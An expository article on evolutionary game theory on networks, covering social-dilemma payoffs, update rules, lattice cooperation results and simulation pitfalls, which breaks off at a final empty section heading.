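# Evolutionary games on graphs: what network structure adds to models of social dilemmas

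## What does it mean to put a social dilemma on a graph?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members follow set strategies, earn payoffs by interacting, and pass on their strategies at a rate that depends on those payoffs. Strategies can spread through reproduction or imitation. The textbook version of the theory assumes a well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. In evolutionary games on graphs, each individual instead occupies a node of a network, plays only with its neighbours, and passes on its strategy only along the links. Most of this work is about whether cooperators, who give up some of their own payoff to help others, can last among individuals who take help and give none.

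The approach grew out of several fields whose researchers still have little contact with one another. Game theory began as a tool for analysing human economic and strategic decisions, and in 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price applied it to animal conflict, replacing rational choice with reproduction. The graph models also inherited the mathematics of chance in finite populations from population genetics. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put a dilemma of cooperation on a lattice, and physicists saw that the result closely resembled the many-particle systems of non-equilibrium statistical physics. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2006) is the standard tutorial for that audience. *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) replaced the lattice with an arbitrary network. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* (Traulsen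 and Glynatsi, 2023) sorted 7,758 publications on evolutionary games by discipline and found 14.6% in computer science, 9.8% in physics, and only 6.0% in mathematical and computational biology. One practical consequence is that the same model appears under several names and with several conventions.

### The games

In a social dilemma, each individual gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Four payoffs define a game with two players and two moves. Two cooperators each get R, the reward. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker's" payoff. Two defectors each get P, the punishment. The ranking of these payoffs determines the type of game.

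| Game | Player's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| | defect | 5 | 1 |
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| | defect | 3 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game (b = 4, c = 2) | cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| | defect | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | cooperate | 3 | −3 |
| | defect | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, so defecting earns more whatever the partner does, yet two defectors earn 1 each while two cooperators earn 3 each. The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector pays nothing. Defecting therefore saves exactly c whatever the partner does, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma at the top of the table it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The constant saving makes the donation game easy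 to solve, and most of the exact theory uses it.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Getting home is worth 4 to each, and clearing the road costs 2, which they split if both shovel. Here T > R > S > P: each driver would rather the other did the work, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, R > T > P > S, so the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. Its numbers in the table come from a version that Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, call the sculling game. Two rowers share a boat, and arriving is worth 2 to each. Arriving in time for a party is worth another 6, but they make the party only if both row. Rowing costs each rower 5. If only one rows, that rower ends up with 2 − 5 = −3 and the passenger with 2.

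The definition given above strictly fits only the prisoner's dilemma, since in the other two games a player sometimes does better by cooperating. Iyer and Killingback define a social dilemma more broadly, as any game in which evolution can hold a population in a state that is worse for everybody than some other available state. All three games fit this definition.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Suppose five people can each put 1 into a pot, which is then tripled and split equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, each nets 2. If one person holds back, the pot pays out 12, or 2.4 each, so that person nets 2.4 and the contributors net 1.4. Each unit contributed returns only 3/5 to the person who gave it. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is larger than 1 and smaller than the group size. With two players and a multiplier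 r, the game is a donation game with b = r/2 and c = 1 − r/2.

### Why defection takes over when everyone meets everyone

The standard tool for a large well-mixed population is the replicator equation, which, as Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, explain, lies at the centre of the traditional theory. If x is the share of the population that follows some strategy, f the payoff of that strategy, and f̄ the average payoff of everybody, then

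dx/dt = x (f − f̄).

A strategy that earns more than the average grows, and one that earns less shrinks.

For the donation game, let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and pays c every time, so it earns bx − c. A defector earns bx. The population average is x(b − c). Subtracting, f − f̄ = (bx − c) − x(b − c) = −c(1 − x), and the equation becomes

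dx/dt = −c x (1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators decline from any starting point until none remain. With c = 1, their share falls from 90% to 10% in about 4.4 units of time. The decline does not depend on the benefit b, which is perhaps the most important thing about the result. Making help a hundred times more valuable does not slow the decline, even though the average payoff, x(b − c), falls toward zero as cooperators disappear.

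The same equation gives different results for the other games. In the table's snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors earn the same when two thirds of the population cooperate, and the population settles there from any mixed start. Everyone then earns about 2.67, slightly less than the 3 they would earn if everyone shovelled. In the stag hunt, everyone ends up rowing if more than 75% of the population cooperate at the start, and nobody does if fewer than 75% do. The question to ask about a network therefore depends on the game. In the donation game, it is whether the network can prevent the otherwise certain extinction of cooperation, while in the snowdrift game it is whether the network raises or lowers a level of cooperation that would exist anyway.

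Why did b cancel? Because cooperators and defectors met cooperators equally often, and so received the same help. Suppose that they do not. If a cooperator's partners cooperate with probability q, and a defector's partners with probability q′, then cooperators out-earn defectors by

b(q − q′) − c.

The difference q − q′, called the assortment, is the extent to which cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. It is zero in an infinite well-mixed population and slightly negative, −1/(N − 1), in a finite one of N individuals, because a cooperator cannot be its own partner. Cooperation in the donation game requires a mechanism that makes assortment positive and keeps it positive, and a network is one such mechanism.

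### Nodes, links and neighbours

A graph, or network, is a set of nodes (also called vertices) and a set of links (or edges) between pairs of them. In these models every node holds one individual. Two individuals are neighbours if a link joins them, and the number of neighbours a node has is its degree, k. The older theory of well-mixed populations covers the special case in which every node is linked to every other, called the complete graph.

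A graph is regular if every node has the same degree. The most common example is the square lattice, a grid on which each individual has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals count. Modellers usually join opposite sides of the grid so that no individual is on a border. A random regular graph also gives everyone k neighbours but places the links at random. An Erdős–Rényi random graph links each pair of nodes with the same fixed probability, so degrees vary moderately around their mean.

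Two other types were designed to look more like real societies. A small-world network is built by linking each person on a ring to the nearest few people, then moving a small fraction of the links to random destinations. The moved links act as shortcuts that connect any two people in a few steps, while most neighbourhoods stay intact. In a scale-free network, most nodes have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. A common method, due to Barabási and Albert, adds nodes one at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. The extreme case of unevenness is the star, in which one hub is linked to every other node and there are no other links.

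Degree does not capture whether an individual's neighbours also know each other. The clustering coefficient does, by measuring the fraction of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked, averaged over all nodes. On the four-neighbour lattice it is 0, because no two neighbours of a node are linked. If diagonal neighbours also count, 12 of the 28 pairs are linked, and the coefficient rises to about 0.43. Real networks vary a good deal, including those that Iyer and Killingback used. Among 4,786 high-energy physicists linked by co-authorship, the average degree was 5.3 and the clustering coefficient 0.64. Among about 13,000 Facebook users in New Orleans, the figures were 47.5 and 0.27.

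### Collecting payoffs

In the basic model, each individual plays the same move against all its neighbours, so it cannot cooperate with one and defect against another. Models differ in how they calculate its payoff. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) adds up the payoffs from all neighbours, while *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) takes the average. Iyer and Killingback let an individual play one randomly chosen neighbour per step. On a regular graph, where every individual has k neighbours, adding and averaging differ only by a factor of k, which amounts to a change of units. On an uneven network they are different models, because adding lets a hub with a hundred neighbours earn a hundred times what a peripheral node earns, whereas averaging removes that advantage.

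Players may also learn from different people than the ones they play with. Allen and Nowak treat the general case with two graphs on the same set of nodes. The interaction graph shows who plays with whom, and the replacement graph shows whose strategy can replace whose. A shopkeeper, for example, may deal with customers all day but copy the habits of other shopkeepers. Most papers use one graph for both, mainly for simplicity.

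### Update rules

A model needs an update rule to turn payoffs into changes of strategy. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness, which rises with payoff. Birth-death updating reverses the order. One individual from the whole population reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Competition to reproduce is therefore limited to the neighbours of the empty place under death-birth updating, but includes the whole population under birth-death updating.

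Pairwise comparison has a more social flavour. A random individual looks at one random neighbour and decides whether to copy it. The usual formula for the probability of copying is the Fermi function, borrowed from physics,

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the individual's own and β says how much payoffs count. With equal payoffs the probability is one half. With β = 1 and a neighbour who earns 1 more it is 0.73, and if the neighbour earns 1 less it is 0.27, so people sometimes copy their inferiors. Imitate-the-best allows no such errors: each individual takes over the strategy of whoever earned most among itself and its neighbours. Nowak and May's lattice used a rule of this kind.

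Another variant, imitation updating, works like death-birth updating, except that the individual whose strategy is up for revision can also keep it, with a chance proportional to its own fitness. Chen (2011) analyses both rules in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* classifies death-birth and birth-death as genetic processes, and imitation and pairwise comparison as cultural ones. The distinction isn't strict, since Nowak and colleagues also interpret death-birth updating as social learning. In their interpretation, a random person decides to reconsider their strategy and picks among the neighbours' strategies in proportion to their success.

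### Selection strength and fixation

Payoff is rarely the only thing that matters to an individual's success, and the models express this with a baseline. A common choice is

F = 1 + δf,

where f is the payoff from the game, F is fitness, and δ is the selection strength: how strongly payoffs influence which strategy spreads. (The β of the Fermi function plays the same part.) At δ = 0 the game has no effect at all and strategies spread by luck, which geneticists call neutral drift. Weak selection means that δ is small but not zero. Much of the exact theory, including the well-known b/c > k rule, holds only in that limit.

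Physicists treat the inverse of selection strength as noise, and changing it can change the kind of outcome. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) illustrate this in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* on a 100 × 100 lattice with death-birth updating and payoffs T = 1.7, R = 1 and P = S = 0. When selection strength β is 0.01, the population behaves much as it would under neutral drift, and soon everyone has the same strategy. When β is 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexist in a fluctuating mixture. Computer scientists often use even stronger selection. Traulsen and Glynatsi mention simulations that replace the worst 10% of a population with offspring of the best 10%, which a biologist would call strong selection.

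Without mutation or experimentation, a finite population can only end up as all cooperators or all defectors, because no one can copy a strategy that has vanished. The natural measure of success is then the fixation probability, the chance that a strategy starting from one individual spreads to the whole population. Under neutral drift, every node eventually holds a strategy descended from just one of the N original individuals. Their chances of being that ancestor add up to 1, so a cooperator placed on a random node has a fixation probability of 1/N. Theorists say that selection favours cooperation when the game raises this probability above 1/N. Allen and Nowak instead ask whether a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators.

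Random placement matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a neutral newcomer's chance of taking over an uneven network depends on where it starts. Only the average over all starting nodes is 1/N.

### One step by hand

Five nodes with links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5 form a triangle with a tail. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, and nodes 4 and 5 defect. They play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium*, which models cells in a sheet of tissue, gives a formula for averaged payoffs. An individual earns b times the share of its neighbours who cooperate, minus c if it cooperates itself. Its fitness is 1 + δf, where f is this payoff and δ = 0.1 in this example.

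| Node | Strategy | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | cooperate | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | cooperate | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 4 | defect | 1 of 2 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 5 | defect | 0 of 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Under death-birth updating, node 4 dies with probability 1/5. Its neighbours are node 3, a cooperator with fitness 1.10, and node 5, a defector with fitness 1.00. If node 4 dies, the cooperator fills the empty place with probability 1.10/2.10 = 0.524, compared with 0.5 without selection. If payoffs were added up instead of averaged, node 3 would earn 3 and have fitness 1.3, and the probability would rise to 0.565.

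Node 3 is the only other node whose strategy can change. If it dies, nodes 1, 2 and 4 compete to fill it, and the defector wins with probability 1.15/3.55 = 0.324, just under the neutral 1/3. When node 1, 2 or 5 dies, all its neighbours share its strategy, so nothing changes. In a single step, then, the cooperators gain a node with probability 0.105 (0.100 in the neutral case) and lose one with probability 0.065 (0.067 in the neutral case). Both shifts favour the cooperators and are tiny, as expected under fairly weak selection.

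The defector on node 4 earned 1.5, more than the 1 earned by its cooperating neighbour on node 3, because it benefits from that neighbour's cooperation without cooperating in return. Under death-birth updating, this payoff has no effect when node 4 itself is replaced, because only its neighbours compete for the empty node. Under pairwise comparison, the payoff does affect whether node 4 changes strategy, and with β = 0.1 it would copy node 3 with probability 0.49. Under imitate-the-best, it would go on defecting.

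Birth-death updating reverses the result on the same graph with the same payoffs. The five fitnesses add up to 5.65. Node 3 reproduces with probability 1.10/5.65 and sends its offspring to node 4 one time in three, so the cooperators gain a node with probability 0.065, against 0.067 under neutral drift. Node 4 reproduces with probability 1.15/5.65 and sends its offspring to node 3 half the time, so the cooperators lose a node with probability 0.102, against 0.100. This happens even though cooperators earn an average payoff of 1.67, against 0.75 for defectors, and assortment is strongly positive at 0.64. The cooperators with the highest payoffs are nodes 1 and 2, but their offspring can replace only other cooperators.

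## How can cooperators survive among defectors on a lattice?

In the lattice model that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992, as in the five-node example, the outcome depends on who is next to whom. Each cell of a square grid holds one player, who plays against the eight surrounding players and itself. The payoffs are R = 1, P = S = 0 and a temptation T between 1 and 2, so players earn something only from cooperators. Nowak and May write the temptation as b, which is not the benefit b of the donation game.

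Each player adds up its nine payoffs, and then all players apply the imitate-the-best rule simultaneously. The rule involves no randomness, so T and the starting pattern determine every later state. Other researchers began to dispute the assumption of simultaneous updating in 1993.

### Counting neighbours

A single defector in a field of cooperators earns 8T, because all eight of its neighbours cooperate. Each of those neighbours has one defector next to it and earns 8, while the cooperators one step further out earn the full 9. A neighbour of the defector is next to both the defector and cooperators earning 9, so it copies the defector if 8T > 9, that is, if T > 1.125.

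This produces a 3×3 block of defectors, whose members earn much less than the lone defector did. The centre touches only defectors and earns 0. The middle cell of a side touches three cooperators and earns 3T, and a corner touches five and earns 5T. The cooperators around the block have neighbours that earn 9, so the block grows only if 5T > 9, or T > 1.8. Between 1.6 and 1.8 the block does not change. Below 1.6 it shrinks back to a single cell within two steps.

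A lone cooperator in a field of defectors earns 1, from playing itself, while its neighbours earn T, so it vanishes at once. In a 2×2 block, each cooperator earns 4. Defectors outside the block touch at most two cooperators and so earn at most 2T, which means the block grows to 4×4 if T < 2. Along the straight sides of larger blocks, a cooperator earns 6 and the defector facing it earns 3T, which gives the same condition.

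When T is between 1.8 and 2, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors can both grow. At T = 1.9, a defector on a corner earns 9.5, more than the 9 that cooperators behind the front earn. A defector on a straight edge earns 5.7, less than the 6 that the cooperators facing it earn. Defectors therefore spread from the corners of their territory and retreat along its sides. A 3×3 block of defectors grows to 5×5, and then the middle cell of each side turns back to cooperation. This makes the boundary ragged, creating new corners and edges, so neither strategy takes over.

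Self-play matters because it adds one point to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's. A defector earns 0 against itself. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, mostly analyses the version without self-play.

| Event | With self-play | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|
| A lone defector takes over its neighbours | 8T > 9, so T > 1.125 | 8T > 8, so T > 1 |
| A 3×3 block of defectors grows | 5T > 9, so T > 1.8 | 5T > 8, so T > 1.6 |
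| Cooperators advance along a straight edge | 3T < 6, so T < 2 | 3T < 5, so T < 1.667 |
| A 2×2 block of cooperators grows | 2T < 4, so T < 2 | 2T < 3, so T < 1.5 |

Without self-play, the range in which both sides expand is only a third as wide, from 1.6 to 1.667. Within it, Nowak found that most starting patterns lead to roughly 30% cooperators in the long run, although the pattern keeps changing. A single defector in a world of cooperators produces a growing, carpet-like figure with the same share of cooperators inside it. A finite grid has finitely many possible patterns, so the pattern must eventually repeat, but this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Cooperators can also invade a field of defectors by moving across it in a particular cluster of ten, and when two such clusters collide, they can set off a general expansion.

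Cooperators dominate below that narrow range and defectors above it, though in both cases the outcome depends heavily on the starting pattern. The range also depends on the grid. With four neighbours it runs from 1.333 to 1.5, and on a hexagonal lattice Nowak found coexistence only in more static forms.

### When cooperation has a real cost

With P = S = 0, a player who meets a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, point out that this puts the 1992 game on the borderline between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. They kept the eight neighbours but made cooperating reduce a player's own payoff in every encounter. They also replaced imitate-the-best with a form of pairwise comparison in which a player copies only a neighbour who earned more, with a probability proportional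 to the difference in payoffs.

A small square of cooperators among defectors could still spread across this lattice as long as the cost stayed below about 15% of the benefit, a benefit-to-cost ratio above roughly 6.7. Near that limit, the cooperators broke up into compact islands, which needed about 60 members to last, far more than the four that suffice in the 1992 model. The islands survived because their boundaries were short. Even under the harshest conditions in which cooperators survived, they had on average at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones.

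Other versions are even less favourable to cooperators. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, simulated a lattice with four neighbours on which players copy one another according to the Fermi function, with a little noise. Cooperators died out once c/(b − c) rose above 0.021, so they survived only when the benefit of helping was more than about 48 times its cost. Cooperators always die out in the well-mixed donation game, so this lattice does help them, but only within that narrow range.

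### Why a lattice can hurt in the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, cooperators persist even without a network. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that a lattice often lowers their share instead of raising it. Their 2005 review, *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, expresses the result in terms of v = c/(2b − c), the cost of cooperation relative to the net benefit of mutual cooperation. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − v. The lattice raises the share above this level only when v is small.

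For eight neighbours, Fu and colleagues put the turning point at about v = 0.1, which corresponds to a benefit 5.5 times the cost. Nearly everyone on the lattice cooperates below this value. At higher values, the share of cooperators is often more than ten percentage points lower on the lattice than in a well-mixed population. Cooperators die out on the lattice when v exceeds 7/9, although a well-mixed population would still contain up to 22% of them.

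The 7/9 threshold also comes from counting neighbours. Rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the snowdrift payoffs are T = 1 + v and S = 1 − v. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 8(1 − v), and each of its eight neighbours earns 1 + v. The cooperator survives if 8(1 − v) ≥ 1 + v, which means v ≤ 7/9.

A lone cooperator dies out in the prisoner's dilemma but does very well here. With v = 0.5 it earns 4 while each defector around it earns 1.5, so its neighbours start to copy it. But a defector that touches four cooperators earns 6, whereas a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns only 5.5. Gaps between cooperators therefore tend to stay open, and cooperation spreads in thin branches instead of solid blocks. This happens because the best reply in this game is always the opposite of what the neighbour does.

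Branches have long boundaries, and defectors collect along them. According to Fu and colleagues, when v is about 0.32, only half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 68% in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs.

A rough calculation shows how this lowers the total. With b = 4 and c = 2 for the two drivers from the earlier table, a cooperator with a share q of cooperating neighbours earns 2 + q per game, and a defector with a share q′ earns 4q′. If q and q′ are equal, the payoffs balance when two thirds of the population cooperate. If q is instead ten percentage points lower than q′, the payoffs balance at q = 0.53 and q′ = 0.63, and only 58% of the population cooperates. A lattice does not force the two average payoffs to be equal, so the 58% is only illustrative, but the direction of the change is right.

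The effect does not seem to depend on the details of the simulation. Hauert's interactive tutorial, EvoLudo, lets readers switch between square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, and between updating all players at once and one at a time. Under these variations, the lattice still helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma and mostly hurts them in the snowdrift game. Fu and colleagues suggest using the shapes of patches of cooperating microbes to diagnose which game is being played, with compact patches pointing to a prisoner's dilemma and thread-like ones to a snowdrift game.

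### The same eight neighbours without the lattice

A lattice does two things at once. It limits each player to a few partners, and it arranges those partners so that many of them are also partners of each other. A random regular graph limits each player's partners in the same way, but two linked players hardly ever share one. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, used this to separate the two effects. The study, from January 2026, compares a 100 × 100 lattice with a random regular graph of 10,000 nodes, both with degree 8, under Nowak and May's payoffs and imitation rule but without self-play. Half the players cooperate at the start. For each value of T and each network there were 1,000 runs of about 100 steps, and these are the average shares of cooperators at the end:

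| T | Lattice | Random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 93.7% | 91.7% |
| 1.30 | 90.3% | 43.4% |
| 1.50 | 90.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.60 | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.65 | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.80 | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| 2.00 | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

At T = 1.5, almost all players on the lattice cooperate, while almost none on the random graph do. Degree cannot explain the difference, because it is 8 in both. Above T = 5/3, the random graph has more cooperators than the lattice. At T = 1.7 it has about twenty times as many, though both numbers are tiny.

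The surviving clusters explain both halves of the table. On the lattice with T above 5/3, every surviving cluster is a solid rectangle at least three cells wide. At T = 1.7, 77% are 3×3 and 19% are 3×4. On the random graph at the same T, 58% of surviving clusters are stars, in which one central cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours, and another 23% are double stars, with two linked centres and fourteen outer members.

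The rectangle and the star each contain a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. This cooperator earns 8 and the outer members all touch it, so they keep copying it. A defector next to a 3×3 block earns at most 3T, so the block is safe until T reaches 8/3. An isolated star is safe until T reaches 8.

The star cannot grow. Each outer member has only one cooperating neighbour, the centre, and earns 1, while the defector next to it earns at least T and so has no reason to switch. In a 3×3 block, the middle cooperator on each side earns 5, because the cells beside and behind it are neighbours of it and of one another. The defectors it faces earn at most 3T, so the block expands as long as T is below 5/3. Geometry therefore matters as well as degree, because it lets cooperators at the edge of a cluster support each other and earn enough for outsiders to copy them.

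An unfinished star can still convert its remaining defectors, but not easily. If m of the centre's neighbours cooperate, the centre earns m, and a defector beside it with q cooperating neighbours earns qT. The defector switches only if m > qT. With T = 1.5, a centre with three cooperating neighbours fails to convert a defector that has a second cooperator next to it. Half the population cooperates at the start, so these extra cooperators are common, which is why the random graph loses cooperation so early.

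At high T neither shape grows, and the outcome depends on how many happen to form in the first few steps. At T = 1.7, runs left an average of 2.1 stable clusters on the random graph and 0.23 on the lattice. Segovia-Martin interprets the lattice's collapse near T = 5/3 in the same way. At T = 1.65 a 3×3 block can still barely expand, since 3T is 4.95, just below 5, but the irregular clusters that do most of the spreading at lower T have already stopped.

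That reading is plausible, but the figures for T between 1.60 and 1.66 come from runs that stopped before the lattice had settled. On average, runs ended with more than 60 unstable clusters, and at T = 1.65 the share of cooperators had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across runs. Nowak's long-run figure of about 30% is probably a better guide to the eventual share in this range.

### Do shared neighbours always help?

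Hauert and Szabó got the opposite ranking. When every player had four neighbours, cooperators did markedly better on random regular graphs than on the square lattice, and a lattice with 3% of its links randomly rewired fell in between. They had expected breaking up neighbourhoods to hurt cooperators. Their model differs from Segovia-Martin's in degree, payoffs, noise and timing, and neither study varies these one at a time, so it is hard to say which one reverses the result. One possible cause is that the four-neighbour lattice has a clustering coefficient of 0, so it lacks the mutual support that keeps the edge of a 3×3 block strong.

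Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, come closer to isolating the effect of shared neighbours. They used a public goods game in which each player collects a payoff only from the group of itself and its neighbours, and they compared lattices at the same ratio of multiplier to group size. The cleanest comparison is between the square lattice and the kagome lattice, a weave of triangles that meet at their corners. Each player has four neighbours on both, but linked players share a neighbour only on the kagome lattice, where more players cooperate. Among flat lattices, cooperation rose with the number of neighbours, from three on the honeycomb to eight on the square grid with diagonals. Cubic and four-dimensional lattices, where linked players share no neighbours, did not fit the trend.

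With almost no noise, when each unit contributed returns between half a unit and one unit to the contributor, cooperators die out on the four-neighbour square lattice but coexist with defectors on the kagome, triangular and eight-neighbour lattices. On the honeycomb lattice, any clusters that survive the first steps stop changing. Even in this family of models, though, shared neighbours do not always help cooperation. When players also collect payoffs from the groups centred on each of their neighbours, Flores and colleagues found that sharing neighbours helps only in some cases.

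## How are these models simulated, and what can distort the result?

Most of these models have no exact solution, so researchers simulate them. Choices that look like programming details can determine which strategies survive. Hauert and Szabó found more cooperators on a random regular graph than on a square lattice, while Segovia-Martin mostly found fewer.

### The standard procedure

Physicists in this field mostly use Monte Carlo simulation, in which random numbers decide who meets whom and who copies whom. In 1998 Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, set out the version that most later work follows. For the donation game, with payoffs added up over neighbours, it looks like this:

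```
build a network of N nodes and list the neighbours of each
set s[i] to 1 (cooperate) or 0 (defect) at random for every node i

payoff(i) = sum over the neighbours j of i of (b * s[j] - c * s[i])

repeat for (transient + sampling) Monte Carlo steps:
    repeat N times:
        i = a random node
        j = a random neighbour of i
        p = 1 / (1 + exp((payoff(i) - payoff(j)) / K))
        with probability p, set s[i] = s[j]
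    if the transient is over:
        record the share of cooperators, sum(s) / N

return the average of the recorded shares
```

One Monte Carlo step consists of N draws, so each player gets one chance to revise on average, but in each step about 37% of players get none and others get two or more. Researchers have to discard the transient, the early period in which the share of cooperators still depends on how the program placed them. They then repeat the simulation with new random strategies and, if the network is random, a new network each time. Segovia-Martin used a single random regular graph for all 1,000 runs, so the spread between runs reflects the starting strategies but not the graph. That probably matters little with 10,000 nodes of equal degree, but it would matter more on a small network or one dominated by a few hubs.

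The formula for p is the Fermi function, with the noise K in place of 1/β. K determines how large a payoff difference must be before players respond to it reliably. If a neighbour earns 1 less, a player copies that neighbour about once in 22,000 comparisons at K = 0.1, in 12% of comparisons at K = 0.5, and in 48% at K = 10, where payoffs hardly affect the choice. Since the formula depends only on the ratio of payoff difference to K, doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K, so a value of K can be interpreted only alongside the payoffs.

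Noise changes the results considerably. Szabó and Tőke used Nowak and May's payoffs and had each player play four neighbours and itself. Cooperators died out at a temptation of T = 1.847 when the noise level K was 0.1, but at only 1.664 when K was 0.5. The level of noise that best supports cooperation also depends on the lattice, according to the review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013). In two-player games on lattices without triangles, such as the four-neighbour square lattice, cooperators do best at some intermediate K. Where triangles overlap across the whole lattice, they do best as K approaches zero. A ranking of two lattices at one level of noise may therefore not hold at another.

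The direction of copying is easy to overlook, but it can change the result. In the program above, a random player considers copying a neighbour. Perc and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a random player tries to impose its strategy on a neighbour. The two rules are equivalent on a regular graph, but very different on a star with one hub and nine outer nodes, even when payoffs have no effect. If players copy, a new strategy that starts on the hub takes over with probability 1/2, because nine revisions in ten are by outer players, who can only copy the hub. If players impose, the probability is 1/82, because nine times in ten an outer player is imposing its strategy on the hub.

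### What to measure

The program returns the stationary share of cooperators, which is their average share once it no longer rises or falls systematically. A finite population must eventually lose one strategy, but on a large lattice with fairly strong selection this can take far longer than any program could run. In that case, the stationary share is a sensible description.

Under weak selection, the average share of cooperators can mislead. One strategy soon takes over, so each run ends at 0% or 100%, and, as Wang and colleagues note, the average over many runs is the probability that cooperators won. A reported share of 50% may then mean that half the runs ended with only cooperators and half with none, rather than that the two strategies coexisted. The fixation probability is the better measure here. To estimate it, the program places one cooperator on a random node, runs until every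 node has the same strategy, records which one it is, and starts again.

Estimating the probability p that a lone cooperator takes over requires many runs, because takeover is rare. With N = 100 and no selection, p = 0.01. The standard error after n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so reducing it to 1% of p, or 0.0001, takes 0.0099/0.00000001 = 990,000 runs. Weak selection shifts p only slightly, and simulations must detect that shift. If the game raises p from 0.0100 to 0.0101, the difference is about one standard error after a million runs and reaches three after about nine million.

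Most runs are short because most lone cooperators disappear quickly. In a well-mixed population of 100, a run without selection takes about 1,000 comparisons on average, so a million runs need about a billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle. In a population of 10,000, the same relative precision takes 100 million runs of nearly 200,000 comparisons each, or about 20,000 times as much computation.

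### Updating everybody at once

In 1993 Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated Nowak and May's experiment on a 99 × 99 lattice, starting with a single defector in the centre. With simultaneous updating they got the same symmetrical pattern. When they let at most one player revise their strategy at a time and kept everything else the same, including the imitate-the-best rule, every player was a defector within about a hundred generations.

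Counting neighbours shows why. In the version with self-play, at T = 1.9, defectors advance from the corners of their territory and retreat along its straight sides, but they retreat only if players revise together. Then the whole row of defectors switches to cooperation, and each new cooperator has others beside it. If players revise one at a time, the first defector to switch has no new cooperators beside it and earns 4. The cooperators behind it now earn 7, but the defectors on either side touch four cooperators and earn 7.6, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting at its next revision. This happens whenever 4T > 7, or T > 1.75. Defectors can still advance from the corners, because that doesn't require simultaneous moves, but cooperators can no longer advance at all.

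Huberman and Glance concluded that the simulations cast doubt on the idea that territory favours cooperation. Martin Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and Robert May replied in 1994, in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation*, that cooperators can also survive when players revise one at a time, if T is lower or if the copying rule gives enough weight to the most successful neighbours. The counting argument supports the claim about T, since below 1.8 a square block of defectors stops growing whether players revise together or one at a time.

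Together, the two papers suggest that the carpets and the coexistence of cooperators and defectors near T = 2 depend on simultaneous updating, but that the survival of cooperators at lower temptations does not.

Timing is also a matter of degree. When Huberman and Glance let players revise one at a time but using out-of-date scores, more cooperators survived the longer the delay. Simultaneous updating suits some cases, since seasons can synchronise reproduction in plants and animals, but people rarely revise their habits at the same time. Szabó and Tőke later cited Huberman and Glance as evidence that timing makes no difference, although the two had found that it does.

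In the snowdrift game, the timing of updates hardly matters when players are pure cooperators or defectors. According to EvoLudo, when players instead cooperate with some probability, timing determines whether a lattice lowers or raises cooperation. If all players update simultaneously, the average probability of cooperating is about 10% on the lattice, compared with 30% in a well-mixed population. If one player updates at a time, the lattice raises cooperation.

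A programmer can introduce simultaneous updating by accident, by calculating all payoffs at the start of a Monte Carlo step and writing the new strategies into a separate list. Perc and colleagues warn that simultaneous updating can produce spurious results, especially when K is close to zero.

### Small lattices and slow transitions

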